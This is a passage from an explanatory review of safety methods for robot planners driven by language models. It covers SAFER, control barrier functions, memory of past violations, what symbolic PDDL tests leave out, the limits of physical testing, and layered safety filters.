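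The planner receives only the order of the risks, not their size, so one action is ranked safest even when every available action is dangerous. A risk limit above which the robot stops and asks for help would address this. The benefit also depends on the predictor's accuracy. When Li and colleagues trained the predictor's image-processing part from scratch, the predictions were poor and the simulated robot collided as often as it did with no predictor.

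*Safety Aware Task Planning via Large Language Models in Robotics* (Khan, Andrev and colleagues, 2025) presents SAFER, a system in which a second language model comments on a plan's safety before the planner revises it. A language model then counted violations of 15 criteria on 40 simulated tasks. Compared with GPT-4o without SAFER, the count was 47% lower for SAFER with GPT-4o and 77.5% lower for SAFER with DeepSeek-R1, so the second figure also reflects the change of model. On average, about 18 violations per task remained with GPT-4o and about eight with DeepSeek-R1.

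SAFER's other part acts on the robot's movements. A *control barrier function* $h(x)$ is a number that stays at or above zero as long as the robot is safe, such as its distance from a person minus the required distance. In the simplest version, the controller may issue only commands for which

$$\dot h(x) \ge -\gamma\, h(x)$$

where $\dot h$ is how fast $h$ changes and $\gamma$ is a positive constant. Among those commands, it picks the one closest to what the planner wanted. With $\gamma$ at one per second, a robot half a metre outside the limit may approach a stationary person at up to 0.5 metres per second. At ten centimetres it must slow to 0.1, and at the limit it may come no closer.

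This is stronger protection than a comment from a language model, because it applies whatever the plan is. But the controller needs data on where the person is. In Khan and colleagues' one hardware demonstration, an arm drew back from an approaching person, who wore a tracking helmet.

In *Learning Safe Robot Planning from Unsafe Experiences*, Zhao, Du and An store past violations and block commands that resemble them. The safety rate in their preliminary tests was 94% with this memory and 52% without it. The memory could not help with a new type of hazard until that hazard had caused a violation.

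### What symbolic tests leave out

In a PDDL test, every listed fact is true, the planner is given all of them, and every action works. A robot's information can be wrong or incomplete, and its actions can fail.

The safe block plan puts B on the table and C on B. If the camera confuses A with B, the robot stacks C on A, the fragile block, even though the plan passed VAL's check. If the gripper slips, B may land on A although no step put it there. If each action has a 1% chance of going wrong, a 20-step plan has an 18% chance that at least one will. The plan also doesn't describe the arm's path between positions, so the arm may knock A over on the way.

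Fan and colleagues' trial with a desktop robot arm addresses only part of this. It used one Blocksworld problem with a rule about the order of two stacking steps. The arm ran a safe plan from their trained model and an unsafe plan that copied a violation by a classical planner. That planner worked in PDDL2, a version of the planning language PDDL with no field for such rules. The unsafe plan caused a collision, which shows that the rule mattered physically. The trial doesn't show that the trained model plans more safely than a classical planner that has the rule. One clean run is also compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%, so the trial is a demonstration and doesn't measure how often the model fails. Liu and colleagues, who also ran two trials on real robots, decline to draw statistical conclusions from them.

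Google DeepMind's ASIMOV results, which cover only answers to questions, don't fill this gap either.

### How far can testing go?

Physical testing is more practical than it may sound. At ten minutes each, 3,000 trials take 500 hours, which ten robots could complete in a little over six working days. Setting up realistically varied trials would probably take longer than running them, and dummies would have to stand in for people.

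For very rare harms, showing a rate below one in a million takes about three million trials without harm, or 57 years of continuous work for one robot. Mathematically proving that the planner is safe is not currently possible because the available tools work only for small networks, according to *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026). That paper proposes verifying a small safety module and using the large model to interpret the scene and the task. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey, also recommends certified filters between the model and the motors, and argues that limiting the model's errors matters more than improving its average behaviour.

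Separate safeguards can bring the rate down much faster than testing can. If a planner writes a dangerous plan once in 1,000 times and a filter misses one dangerous plan in 1,000, harm gets through once in a million times, provided the two fail independently. A planner and a filter that rely on the same camera will both miss a child whom the camera doesn't show. Testing them separately would not reveal this, so the developer also has to test them together and introduce faults into whatever they share, as Liu and colleagues did when they corrupted the position the drone sent.
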